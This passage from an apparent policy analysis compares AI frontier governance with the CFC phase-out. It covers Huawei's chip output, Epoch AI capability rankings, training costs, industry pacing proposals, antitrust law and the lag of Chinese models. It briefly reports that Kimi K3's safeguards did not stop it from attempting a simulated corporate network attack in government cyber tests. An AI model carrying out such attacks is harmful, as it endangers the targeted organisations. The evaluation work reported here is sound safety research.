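| 2026, Wall Street Journal's sources | All Huawei AI chips | 1,500,000 | 22% | 3% |

Some of the disagreement may come from confusing chips with dies. The Journal's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is close to Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies. If the Journal's sources were counting dies, its 2025 figure would mean about 375,000 two-die chips, which is within the range that people familiar with Huawei's plans gave. Bloomberg's totals also include dies already in stock, so they don't measure a single year's production.

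The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips looks too low as a count of what Huawei sold. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion in 2025. For 200,000 chips, that would be an average price of $37,500, well above the $25,000 that Nvidia earned on each chip of the H100's generation. For 375,000 chips, it would be a more believable $20,000, although the revenue may include other equipment. Huawei's estimated shipments in the last quarter of 2025 alone were equivalent to 132,000 H100s, or about 165,000 910Cs at that chip's rated speed. The department may have left out chips that used TSMC's dies.

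Counting Huawei's Chinese rivals would not change the totals much. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 accelerators in 2026, but its best chip is slower than Nvidia's A100 from 2020. McGuire calculates that those 300,000 chips would have 12 per cent of the computing power of 800,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

### A protected market and a widening gap

One view is that export controls have given Huawei a market it could not have won on its own. Huang says Nvidia's share of China's accelerator market has fallen to zero. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed large orders with Huawei, which expects its revenue from AI processors to rise to about $12 billion in 2026. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in the autumn that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). These sales pay for the next generation of chips and give software engineers a reason to adapt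 their programs to Huawei's hardware.

The Chinese government has done at least as much as the US government to protect this market. World Journal reports that Chinese regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, and that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called those who refused to buy domestic chips traitors. This weakens the argument that the United States could slow Huawei by selling China more chips, since the Chinese government might keep them out.

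Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that Chinese accelerators were only two years behind American ones, and that their one real problem was manufacturing capacity. He expected the shortage to last through 2028 but to ease considerably within about five years. If he is right, export controls will have given the United States a few years but also created a permanent competitor.

McGuire, who opposes selling the H200 to China, thinks Huawei is falling further behind. Even in his most generous scenario, where Huawei's output rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, their total computing power falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. This is because Nvidia is also making more chips each year, and each new generation is much faster. Huawei's sales also seem to be growing more slowly. It expects its AI revenue to grow by 60 per cent in 2026, while Nvidia's total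 revenue roughly doubled in the year to October.

The best way to judge McGuire's claim is to compare the growth of Huawei's total computing power with Nvidia's. If Huawei's output is 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, a seventeenfold increase, about what China plans for advanced wafers, would bring it to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. By 2030 Nvidia's output will almost certainly be several times larger. To catch up, China would need to meet its wafer target and also get much more computing power from each wafer, which will be difficult at 7 nanometres.

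Whether the chokepoint ends depends most on how many advanced wafers Chinese fabs can make without foreign machines, parts or engineers. The number of Aishengna machines in regular production and CXMT's monthly output of usable HBM would be early signs. A working chip from the Shenzhen prototype would be a much bigger step, but progress would then depend on how many wafers such a machine can process in a day.

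The gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output could keep widening even as the chokepoint disappears. If 1.5 million Huawei chips were each worth half an H100, a year's output would equal 750,000 H100s, enough for seven training clusters of 100,000. Even if Nvidia had made thirty times as much, those clusters might be enough to develop a dangerous capability that a government wanted to keep out of reach. Illegal CFC-11 production was also small compared with production in the 1980s, but it did measurable harm.

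### Several monopolies at once

A CFC plant needed only well-known chemistry and ordinary equipment. To make an accelerator without any foreign suppliers, China needs replacements for ASML's machines, Zeiss's mirrors, TSMC's process and SK Hynix's memory, along with many lesser-known products such as light-sensitive film. CXMT's packaging plant alone will cost more than sixteen times what the Multilateral Fund paid to close China's whole CFC industry, before adjusting for inflation.

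The stages also limit one another. If every accelerator needs two dies and eight stacks of memory, the most a country can make is:

Finished chips = the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (good memory stacks ÷ 8)

With 1.5 million dies and 2 million memory stacks, Huawei could make 250,000 chips, which is in the middle of SemiAnalysis's range for the company in 2025. Doubling the number of dies would not increase that total, because the memory would run out first. Whoever controls the supply of one necessary part can therefore limit production, as long as the buyer has no stockpile and can't smuggle the part in.

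HFC-134a, the coolant that replaced CFC-12, is a closer parallel than CFCs. Developing countries needed about fifteen years to start making it in quantity, then were producing half the world's supply within a decade. If China took as long after ASML's first high-volume EUV machines, it would start making its own in quantity in about 2033, though an EUV machine is far harder to copy than a coolant.

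The output of an independent Chinese chip industry would also be hard to measure from outside China. China let auditors into its CFC plants in return for money from the Multilateral Fund. Huawei has no such reason to let outsiders inspect its records, and the highest estimate of its 2025 chip output is nearly four times the lowest.

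## The companies that train frontier models

A company needs more than chips to produce a frontier model, and the number of companies that can produce one depends on how "frontier" is defined. Only three have led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index since early 2023. Five were within six months of the leader in September 2026, and at least eight American companies could probably pay for a training run as large as any with a published estimate. All these counts are lower than the number of independent companies that made CFCs in 1981, which was about eighteen.

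### Counting by capability

No single test can rank AI models for long, because each new generation soon gets nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines the scores from more than fifty tests, called benchmarks, into one scale. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's general capability to its likely score. Such a curve has the form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

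*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores one half on it. On the resulting scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Since then, the median leading model has kept the lead for about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, but that figure includes changes between models from the same company. By Epoch AI's September scores, the lead passed from one company to another nine times. In the other eight cases, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI led for about 80 per cent of those 27 months,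 Anthropic for 15 per cent and Google for 5 per cent.

Some of these changes in the lead were very close. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead by 0.8 points in one edition of the index but fell 0.3 points short in another. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that gives the probability that one model is better than another. By that method, the comparison between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is closer to a tie than a lead, with a 72 per cent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable.

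A second definition counts the companies that are only slightly behind. If F(t) is the highest score any company had reached by date t, a company whose own best score is S(t) is within m months of the frontier when:

S(t) ≥ F(t − m)

The table applies this test to Epoch AI's scores for 1 September 2026. Each row includes the companies in the rows above it.

| Distance from the frontier | Score needed | Companies | Additions |
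|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 158.6 | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 6 months | 156.2 | 5 | Google, Moonshot, Alibaba |
| 7 months | 155.1 | 8 | xAI, DeepSeek, Meta |
| 12 months | 150.0 | 10 | Z.ai, Thinking Machines |

Shortening the six-month limit by one month reduces the count from five to two, and lengthening it by one month raises the count to eight. Elon Musk's company xAI missed the six-month limit by 0.07 points, which is about two days of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The 90 per cent interval for its score is far wider than that gap, running from 154.5 to 158.3. The count of five is therefore uncertain, and a treaty that covered only those five could leave out an equally capable company.

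The leaders then pulled ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. A company now needed about 162 to be within six months of the leader. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google had reached 166 with Gemini 4 Argon. The best score outside these three companies at the start of September was 157, so the others would have needed a large improvement, about five points, in two months.

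Anthropic and Google also lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon there in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days that month. Customers can use these models only through the developers' own services or approved cloud companies, so a government could stop access by giving orders to a few firms.

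### The cost of a training run

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶. It labels both figures speculative. There are no estimates for the leading closed models of 2026 because the companies disclose too little for outsiders to make them.

A rough calculation converts FLOP into money. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers, and rents for $2 an hour. Then:

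cost = FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2

On those assumptions, GPT-5 would have cost about $90 million to train, slightly more than the Multilateral Fund paid India to stop making CFCs, without adjusting for inflation. Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million. If a 2026 model used ten times as much compute as Grok 4, renting H100s to train it would cost $7 billion, though newer chips would do the work more cheaply. These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and experiments before the final run.

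Training Grok 4 in four months would have taken about 120,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 170 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023, and most of them were doing other work. A newcomer can rent chips instead of building a data centre, but it then depends on cloud companies that may also be its competitors.

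At least eight American companies that train general-purpose models could probably pay for a training run the size of Grok 4's: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One or two Chinese companies might also manage it, but a run ten times as large would need more computing power than all Chinese companies combined owned at the end of 2025.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train the best models of that time. Probably fewer can afford to train the leading models now, because they have become much more expensive, although more capital is also available.

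### What money does not buy

Microsoft and Amazon own more AI chips than any company except Google, but neither has come close to leading the index. In Epoch AI's September data, their best models are from early December 2024 and score 131 and 124, while the leading model at the time scored 137. Both companies have invested in other developers, so they may have had less reason to build their own frontier models.

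The comparison between Grok 4 and GPT-5 also suggests that data, methods and staff matter as well as compute. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored three points lower. Both estimates could be badly wrong, but only a large error would reverse that result.

Meta had a similar problem and partly solved it by hiring. Its Llama 4 models were about seven months behind the frontier when they came out in April 2025. Meta then rebuilt its AI research around a new team, and a year later its Muse Spark model was less than five months behind. Former OpenAI employees started Thinking Machines in early 2025, and by July 2026 the company had matched the score GPT-5 reached eleven months earlier. A few hundred experienced people seem able to bring a well-funded newcomer within a year of the frontier,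 but closing the rest of the gap has been harder.

xAI shows both how quickly a newcomer can catch up and how hard it is to stay level. Musk founded the company in 2023, and two years later Grok 4 was only 0.6 points below the leader. By September 2026 xAI was six points behind, even though its own score had risen by nine. The global supply of new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so a developer that bought the same amount each year would quickly lose ground to its rivals.

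Low prices are another barrier to newcomers. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi quotes SemiAnalysis figures showing that Anthropic's and Google's $200-a-month subscriptions include usage that would cost more than $10,000 at list prices. List prices may be well above the cost of running the models, and most subscribers use much less than their limit. Even so, a newcomer would need either very efficient models or investors willing to cover years of losses. Anthropic had reported only two consecutive profitable quarters when it was preparing to go public in 2026.

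### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the general aim and also promised to admit evaluators, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Musk also supported the proposal.

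Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less willing to support an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied one was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. Meta's delay shows that a company can act alone, but a cautious company could still lose business to its rivals, which is the problem Amodei described.

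On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also does not coordinate the pace of progress, the most difficult part of Amodei's proposal.

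The accord covers all three companies that have led the index. However, it covers only three of the five that were within six months of the frontier in September, and five of the eight that were within seven months. The companies it doesn't cover are all Chinese. Nvidia's signature matters because the company supplies most of the others.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's view that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. If so, the risk grows with the number of companies. If each company had a 95 per cent chance of keeping its commitments, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so is 86 per cent with three companies (0.95³), 66 per cent with eight, and 21 per cent with thirty. In practice the decisions are not independent, because one company's withdrawal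 would give the rest a reason to follow.

#### Developments in November

The November releases showed no sign of a slowdown. Fable 5.2 scored about six points above Epoch AI's earlier trend. But the model's training data ended in June, so Anthropic had probably done much of the work on it before September, and its release is weak evidence about whether the companies will slow down later.

InfoCom reports that Anthropic has since delayed the start of training for its own next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). At the recent rate of progress, scores on the index rise about 1.6 points in six weeks, which is less than Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI released Astra's successor only eight days after Fable 5.2.

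Amodei has also put more emphasis on legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calls for five rules:

- Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test advanced models.
- Evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees.
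- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- The government could block training or use if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards.

Anthropic plans to try the fourth rule with a wait of only 14 days. Amodei would not want to wait much longer than his rivals, and the difference shows how much he thinks the law must do. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) says his proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes them as more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but also quotes members of Congress who want to ban AI that people cannot control.

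OpenAI has begun to admit some embedded evaluators, according to thezvi, and has proposed a way to measure the pace of progress. thezvi, in *AI #196*, describes how it published the perplexity of its models over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average surprise per token)

A token is a word or part of a word, and surprise is higher when the model gave the correct token a lower probability. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Comparing companies would require testing all their models on the same text, which none of them had used in training, and allowing for the different ways they divide words into tokens.

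The larger weakness is that OpenAI's measure applies to base models, which have not yet been trained to reason through problems. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training. Companies could therefore slow their progress in perplexity while their finished models kept improving quickly.

The companies find it easier to cooperate when none of them has to give up an advantage. In early December 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged a rapid move to encryption that resists quantum computers. All of them would suffer if attackers broke existing encryption. The CFC makers' joint toxicity tests worked for a similar reason.

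### Competition law

Courts and competition regulators are very suspicious of agreements among rivals to limit output or delay new products. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The government can prosecute the companies, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses. An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to train larger models for six months could fall under this law, whatever the companies' reasons.

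Companies that agree to limit competition cannot rely on good intentions as a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, which the society said protected the public from unsafe work. The court rejected that argument because the law assumes that competition benefits the public, and engineers were not entitled to decide otherwise among themselves. AI companies would face the same difficulty if they argued that competition makes their products dangerous.

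Companies can also use joint work on a public problem to avoid solving it. In 1969 the US government accused the leading American carmakers of using a joint research programme as cover for a conspiracy to delay pollution-control devices. The companies settled without a trial. An agreement to delay AI models could likewise protect the signatories' profits. Anthropic charges 20 per cent less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor, and it would have less reason to cut prices if it knew no better model was coming.

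The AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a way to organise safety talks without an exemption. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) also say companies can reduce the legal risk, in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Sharing methods for testing whether a model can help build a weapon is probably much safer legally than agreeing on release dates, because each company remains free to decide what to sell. American law has also been more lenient towards joint research since 1984, and it limits the damages when companies notify the government in advance.

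The strongest protection from competition law would be a law that imposes the limit. Governments, not the producers, set the ceilings on CFC production. Companies can lawfully lobby for such limits even if they expect to profit from them. Legislation, which Amodei has turned towards, would therefore avoid much of the problem with competition law and would also bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement.

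But laws can favour incumbents too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed a slowdown. DuPont was in much the same position when it supported limits on CFCs while leading the search for substitutes. The companies' interests don't prove that either proposal is wrong, but they are a good reason for someone else to set the rules.

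### Companies that sell little else

CFCs accounted for about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue and 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon likewise have large businesses that do not depend on selling frontier models, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI. A rule that cut sales of the regulated product by 10 per cent would reduce total revenue by 0.2 per cent at a company that earned 2 per cent of its revenue from that product, and by 10 per cent at a company that sold nothing else.

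Investors make the difference larger. They have financed the specialist laboratories hoping for rapid growth, and Karpf notes that Anthropic has told them its potential market is worth $30 trillion. DuPont could also promise its shareholders a more profitable substitute for CFCs, but nobody has a safer product ready to replace frontier AI as a whole.

However, a slowdown would cost the laboratories less than a phase-out. They could keep selling their existing models, and each model would earn money for longer if rivals could not replace it within weeks. A six-month limit that bound every competitor might even raise profits. The specialist companies would probably resist a long or permanent limit much more strongly, since their value depends on future models.

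Diversified companies are not always easier to persuade either. Of the chief executives who responded to Amodei, Altman, who runs a specialist laboratory, supported him, but Zuckerberg, whose company earns most of its money from advertising, did not. Meta was behind in September, and a slowdown could have kept it there or given it time to catch up. Its share of income from AI is therefore a weaker guide to its position than the corresponding figure was for Hoechst.

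The companies also influence one another by competing for staff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's account of asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Amodei says those companies then became more interested in the same practices. This approach costs nothing and raises few legal problems, but thezvi doubts it is enough, because Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race by building more powerful models.

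### Who counts as an AI developer

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI will be much harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were. He describes a race among many independent actors in which each gains by continuing regardless of what the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone stopped. As the number of actors grows, one actor's restraint does less good, while the temptation to continue stays the same. He also thinks that AI has low entry barriers and no substitutes, and that verification is impossible.

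Much of the disagreement about the number of companies comes from counting different things. Dasdan's argument includes makers of military drones, many of which need nothing like a frontier model. Counts of three or five companies include only those that can produce the most capable general-purpose models. Both ways of counting can be correct, but they lead to different policies. A limit on the largest training runs would need the cooperation of a few companies, but would do little about a drone that runs on a small, older model.

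Even lists of model developers vary widely. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts with 36 major model providers and identifies about 9,700 organisations connected to them, including chip suppliers, investors, universities and customers. Removing those that appeared least often leaves 4,520. The starting list counts Google's AI division and Google DeepMind separately, and includes an image company and several small laboratories. It leaves out Moonshot, which had the third-highest score of any company in September, so its length doesn't necessarily make it a better guide to the frontier than a shorter list.

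The wider group also grows as training costs fall. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP outside a single international laboratory, based on the compute frontier models used at the time. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run that size now costs about $1.4 million, which thousands of companies could afford. Keeping the threshold would mean regulating far more companies than anyone had in mind in 2023, and raising it would leave models as large as 2023's frontier models unregulated. Amodei now writes of a world with "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI.

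A small number of actors does not guarantee an agreement. Dasdan's main evidence is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Only two governments were involved, and each could see what the other was doing, but neither could safely stop first. The leading AI companies are not at war, and the US government could regulate most of them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States. But a rule that American companies thought would help their Chinese competitors would face the same difficulty as in the drone war, even if only one Chinese company were close enough to benefit.

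## Chinese developers close to the frontier

Several Chinese companies are close enough to benefit if American ones slow down. Most estimates from 2026 put them between four and nine months behind. They also rely on the United States in two ways that China's CFC makers did not. Some rent American chips, and several have probably trained their models on answers from American models.

### The companies

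DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer; Liang Wenfeng founded both. It released V4 Pro in April 2026 and V4.1 Flash in September. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes it as almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. By late November, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware).

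Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. It released GLM-5.4 in November. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its shopping and cloud businesses. It offers the large Qwen 4 only as an online service, while most of its rivals publish their models' weights.

Alibaba, Tencent, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the phone maker Xiaomi develop models alongside much larger businesses. DuPont likewise made CFCs alongside much larger businesses. Moonshot and Z.ai sell little besides models. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's AI industry may not make a profit until 2030, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. China has more than 1,100 language models, and their makers are in a price war.

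No Chinese company has led the others for long. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. By May 2026, V4 Pro held that position in CAISI's tests. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, compared with 44 for V4 Pro. Kimi K3 passed GLM-5.2 a month later.

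### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024. It reported training the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, weakened chips made for the Chinese market. The training took 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour), which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

The claim is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter in use and each training token. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

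6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Averaged over the reported GPU hours, that is about a third of an H800 chip's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a large training run.

DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not its earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. At $25,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million. Many people still compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on whole data centres. A fairer comparison is with the rental cost of another final run, such as the roughly $90 million for GPT-5.

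DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It had trained V3 to reason through a problem before answering, by having the model attempt each problem several times while a program marked the results. Training then made the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The method judges each attempt against the others:

advantage = (mark − average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the marks

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This saved DeepSeek the memory and compute that the usual method needed for a second model to judge the attempts.

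A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors worried that cheap models would reduce demand for its chips. Demand has grown enormously since then. The surprise at R1's quality was more justified than the worry about demand. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, against 138.7 for xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later and used nearly 90 times as much compute. The difference is well within the margin of error of either score.

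By December 2025 DeepSeek's V3.2 had reached 144.6, compared with 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot and Alibaba each had a model within a point of V3.2, so DeepSeek had lost its lead over its Chinese rivals even though its models had kept improving. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026.

### How many months behind

On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones from 2023 to late 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The shortest gap probably corresponds to R1, which came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models.

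A developer's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a better model. On Epoch AI's September scores, the leader had passed Moonshot's 157 points during March 2026. If that was the score of Kimi K3, the model was about four months behind when it was released in July, and about eight months behind by 9 November, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 174. These lags are counted from when the leader passed K3's score. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, Moonshot would need more than 14 months to gain the 17 points needed to match Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably closed part of the gap.

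CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI ran nine tests in five fields and combined the results using a simpler version of Epoch AI's method. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of only two months. The table shows some of CAISI's results, in percentages.

| Test | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
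| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 Pro did best on familiar kinds of test and worst on the last three, two of which use non-public questions. On the combined scale, it scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

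CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so it has a stake in the answer. However, it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. It also reported in DeepSeek's favour that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. In 2025 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had found that DeepSeek's earlier models lagged on both cost and performance.

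The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter lag on cyber tasks in July 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its conclusion that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed American models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The lag was somewhat longer for extended attacks on simulated networks. AISI says its finding does not extend to other capabilities. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on Hacker News (*Kimi K3 performs significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models*).

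The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. In 41 tests based on flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

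The political estimates are in the same range. In June, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, estimated the US lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Tom's Hardware suggested in November that the lag might grow to nine months, but gave no source for the figure.

### Why scores can mislead

A developer can choose tests that suit its model. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01. Developers can also train for the tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says many laboratories, in China and elsewhere, buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail. The scores are genuine, but GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than American models with similar scores.

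Easy tests make the leaders look closer together. Lea's headline gap of 3 per cent comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. But DeepSeek's model made about 14 per cent more mistakes.

Small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task 61 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time completes it only 22 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why K3 trailed so far in the simulated network attack.

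For ordinary customers, the practical lag can be shorter than the tests suggest. GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost $0.68 per task, compared with 63 and $2.34 for Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company that needs only a score of 60 has little reason to pay more than three times as much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

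The lag between American and Chinese public releases may also understate the American lead, because American laboratories use some models internally before releasing them.

### Chips from abroad and at home

V3 ran on chips that Nvidia had exported legally. Since then, renting chips has become more important. Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive for developing Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

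The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence only above about 750 H100s, so a developer could still train a modest model slowly without one. DeepSeek would have needed about five months instead of two to train V3 with 750 chips of the type it used. A run the size of GPT-5's would take about seven years. Several unconnected data centres might help with experiments, but training one large model requires chips that exchange data constantly.

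Moonshot is particularly exposed because it prefers foreign providers. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company expects to release major models every 12 months or more, instead of every six, if it loses all foreign computing power. A person who knows its operations said that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall and that Kimi K4 might be delayed until mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It also gave up a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

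DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's accelerators, which would protect it from further American rules but leave it competing for Huawei's scarce chips. The reports of delays rely on anonymous sources and cover only the first days of the rule, so they are better evidence of what the companies fear than of the rule's eventual effect.

### Learning from American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. A developer writes many questions, sends them to the stronger model, and keeps the good answers. It then adjusts its own model to make those answers more likely. Companies do this routinely with their own models, but American developers forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models.

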